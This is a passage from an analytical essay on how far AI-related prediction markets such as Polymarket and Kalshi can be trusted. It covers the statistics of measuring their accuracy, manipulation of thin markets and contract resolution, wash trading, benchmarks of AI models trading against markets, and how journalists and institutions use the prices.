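None of these studies gives an adequate accuracy record for AI contracts alone. Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets with $25 million in volume but considered them too poor to inform a decision, and it reports no separate accuracy score for them. It calls thousands of Metaculus forecasts on global risks, health and technology well calibrated, but gives no separate figure for AI.

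A small collection of 16 prices shows why a record of accuracy is hard to build. Six were on which company would have the best model at the end of March or June 2026, four on the release of Claude 5, five on the date of Anthropic's listing and one on Maine's data-center bill. Their squared errors average 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. But the prices depend on only five events and are not a random sample. Prices that turned out badly wrong, such as the 86% for Claude 5 by the end of March, are also more likely to attract attention.

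Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI contracts priced at 80% really pay 80% of the time. With n independent contracts, the share that pays has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4 / √n.

To detect an error of 10 percentage points, the researcher needs two standard errors to be no more than 0.1, so √n must be at least 8 and n at least 64. With 64 contracts, if the true frequency is 70%, the researcher has only about an even chance of detecting the error. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 140 contracts. Detecting a 5-point error takes about four times as many contracts as detecting a 10-point one.

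The contracts also have to be independent, and AI contracts tend to move together. One strong Gemini model could decide who leads Arena that month, whether a benchmark score passes 90% and whether Google's rivals bring forward their own releases. If every pair of contracts has a correlation of ρ, n contracts contain as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 64 contracts are worth fewer than five independent ones, and a thousand contracts are still worth only about five. Researchers can get more information only from events that don't share the same causes, such as launches by different companies in different years.

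Le's standard errors were about 50 times as large when trades on the same event were treated as related rather than independent. Using a sample 2,500 times smaller would increase the errors by the same amount, so a record of millions of trades may contain far less evidence than its size suggests.

If the monthly best-model contract produced one independent 80% forecast each month, collecting 64 of them would take more than five years. By then the models, companies and traders would all have changed, so a good record from 2026 might be weak evidence that prices in 2031 are accurate.

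### Moving a thin market

A price can also be wrong because someone has deliberately moved it. Moving a price often takes little money, as with the $258 order that shifted the price on a Claude Opus 4.7 release. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the order book for a Kalshi contract on US inflation as it stood six days before the figures came out. Only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was on offer at the best price of 32 cents, although another $3,336 worth was available at 33 cents.

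An AI company preparing to sell shares might want a headline that traders expect it to have the best model. A wealthy supporter might want the same, and a rival might want the reverse. Suppose the true chance that a company will announce AGI by a deadline is 12%, and a thin market prices it correctly. Sellers offer 10,000 Yes contracts at prices spread evenly between 12 and 30 cents. A manipulator can buy them all for about $2,100. The contracts are worth $1,200 on average, so raising the displayed probability from 12% to 30% has an expected cost of $900, a very small advertising expense for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

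Defenders of prediction markets reply that the $900 goes to the people who sold to the manipulator, which makes it a subsidy for anyone who knows the true chance. At the new price, No costs 70 cents and is worth 88, an expected profit of 26% before fees. Traders who notice this should buy No until the price of Yes returns to 12 cents. If they expect more manipulation, they have a reason to study the market in advance, which could make its price more accurate than if nobody had tried to distort it.

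The argument is sound when informed traders are watching and have enough money, but it is weaker for many AI contracts. In June 2026 the price of Polymarket's AGI contract depended on the standing orders of one or two people. If they were asleep, a false price could have lasted long enough for someone to quote it. Traders may also hesitate to bet against a sudden large purchase in a market on a company's plans, because the buyer could be an employee with inside knowledge.

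A distant deadline weakens the correction further, because traders who bet against a false price may have to tie up their money for years. A manipulator could therefore sustain a false price more easily in a market on AGI in 2030 than in one on next week's leaderboard.

Someone who can't move the price profitably might try to change how the contract is resolved. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In February 2025, the UMA token holders who settle disputes decided that an apparent agreement didn't count. In March, a group of Yes holders tried again when they expected Polymarket's staff to be away and few people to vote. They flooded the system with requests to settle the contract as Yes and pushed the vote that way. Astral Codex Ten says this is the only case it knows of in which the voting system broke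 down, as opposed to producing a reasonable disagreement about the rules. A similar group could find plenty to dispute in vaguely worded AI contracts, such as those on AGI.

Traders can also inflate volume through wash trading, in which they trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed purchases by wallets that traded mostly with a few others, a pattern that suggests wash trading but doesn't prove it. Those wallets made up 17.7% of all wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent on purchases. The share could be higher in a small market, where a few thousand dollars of false trading would make an AI contract look several times busier than it is.

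### Markets against AI models and expert forecasters

Polymarket's chief executive has called Polymarket "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Asterisk found too few questions in common to compare Polymarket and Kalshi with Metaculus or Manifold, and concluded that Polymarket and Kalshi haven't demonstrated greater accuracy.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against market prices more directly by giving six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. The models could search the web, take notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money between 12 January and 9 March 2026, from 16.0% to 30.8%. How much research a model did was not correlated with its results. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for about four weeks and could choose among all the markets.

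These losses depend on how the models traded as well as how accurately they forecast. The models bought at whatever price sellers were asking, and Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi contracts bought this way lost 31% on average, compared with 10% for contracts whose buyers posted their own offers and waited. A model could therefore estimate probabilities about as well as the market and still lose money. It could also profit by luck, especially over a short period. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6% on Polymarket with simulated money, but that trial lasted only three days.

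*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes a comparison of AI models with Polymarket that leaves out trading skill. A model gives a probability for a Polymarket question, and its score is the market's squared error minus its own, so a model that copies the market always scores zero. If the market's probability is 60%, the model's is 80% and the event happens, the model scores 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12.

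They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. The 16 AI prices collected above would be far too few to show whether any forecaster beats the market on AI. Small samples also make it hard to judge expert panels, including the Forecasting Research Institute's, which underestimated recent benchmark scores.

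Scores from separate tests can't be compared directly, because some sets of questions are harder than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Claude models on resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes, would have scored 0.216. The models' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but the test didn't compare them with market prices.

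Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also quote older results from ForecastBench, a test that puts forecasting questions to both people and models.

| Forecaster on ForecastBench | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best models, shown the crowd's forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
| Best models, not shown it | 0.136 |

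Superforecasters did clearly better than the models, which did about as well as the public only when they could see what the crowd thought. But the models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI could overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. None of the tests described here includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from them whether AI has already done so.

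If AI forecasters become more accurate than people, they may become the traders who set the price. That could make thin markets more accurate, since a model can track hundreds of small contracts that no expert would have time to follow. It could also make the opinions behind a price less varied. Li and colleagues found that recent Claude models tended to make the same errors on questions about events after their training data ended, and those shared errors would carry over into prices in a market full of similar models.

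### Who uses the prices

News outlets are the most visible users. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2025 prediction markets put the chance of a US strike on Iran's nuclear programme within the week at 58%, while many experts dismissed the idea. In March 2026 the Financial Times used Polymarket odds to show how the war with Iran had changed expectations of US inflation. Asterisk also lists reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal that cite prediction markets. Business publications have quoted market prices on AGI announcements and Anthropic's listing.

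In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten observed that most news sources didn't cite prediction markets, even when readers would care about the odds. During protests in Iran, traders had put $6 million into a contract on whether the supreme leader would lose power, but articles about the protests didn't mention the price. According to Asterisk, journalists use markets to follow stories they already know about. A subject has to be in the news before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price, so a market is unlikely to reveal an AI development that the press has missed.

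Chatbots are a competing source of forecasts. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini whether a new model will change their industry gets an implicit forecast with reasons, and can ask follow-up questions. A writer in Asterisk, who has a business interest in the conclusion, expects most people to prefer this to a bare probability, even if the chatbot is less accurate. Chatbots do have an advantage on questions about AI, because many of these questions, such as how a new model will affect a particular job, don't fit into a contract.

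Evidence that institutions act on the prices is much harder to find. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have experimented with internal markets. The Asterisk study's author, who built Google's current market in 2020, says all these trials were small. He says energy traders and shipping companies benefit most clearly from public contracts on the war with Iran, but he doesn't identify a company that changed its plans. He gives no example of an AI laboratory, an investor or a government office acting on the price of an AI contract. In his clearest example of someone acting on a forecast, he cancelled a trip himself after Metaculus alerted him to COVID-19 in February 2020.

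Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 suggest that useful questions don't attract users by themselves. In 2021 it offered weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They drew an average of about $8,000 each. One contract asked whether German cases would pass a certain level in late December. It was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. Asterisk found no sign that a hospital system or public health agency had adopted the prices.

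Sarma and colleagues suggest one reason officials make little use of forecasts in general. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular decision would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking how AI timelines would change under different investments or policies. Metaculus has already offered such conditional questions, but according to Asterisk, their intended users haven't taken them up.
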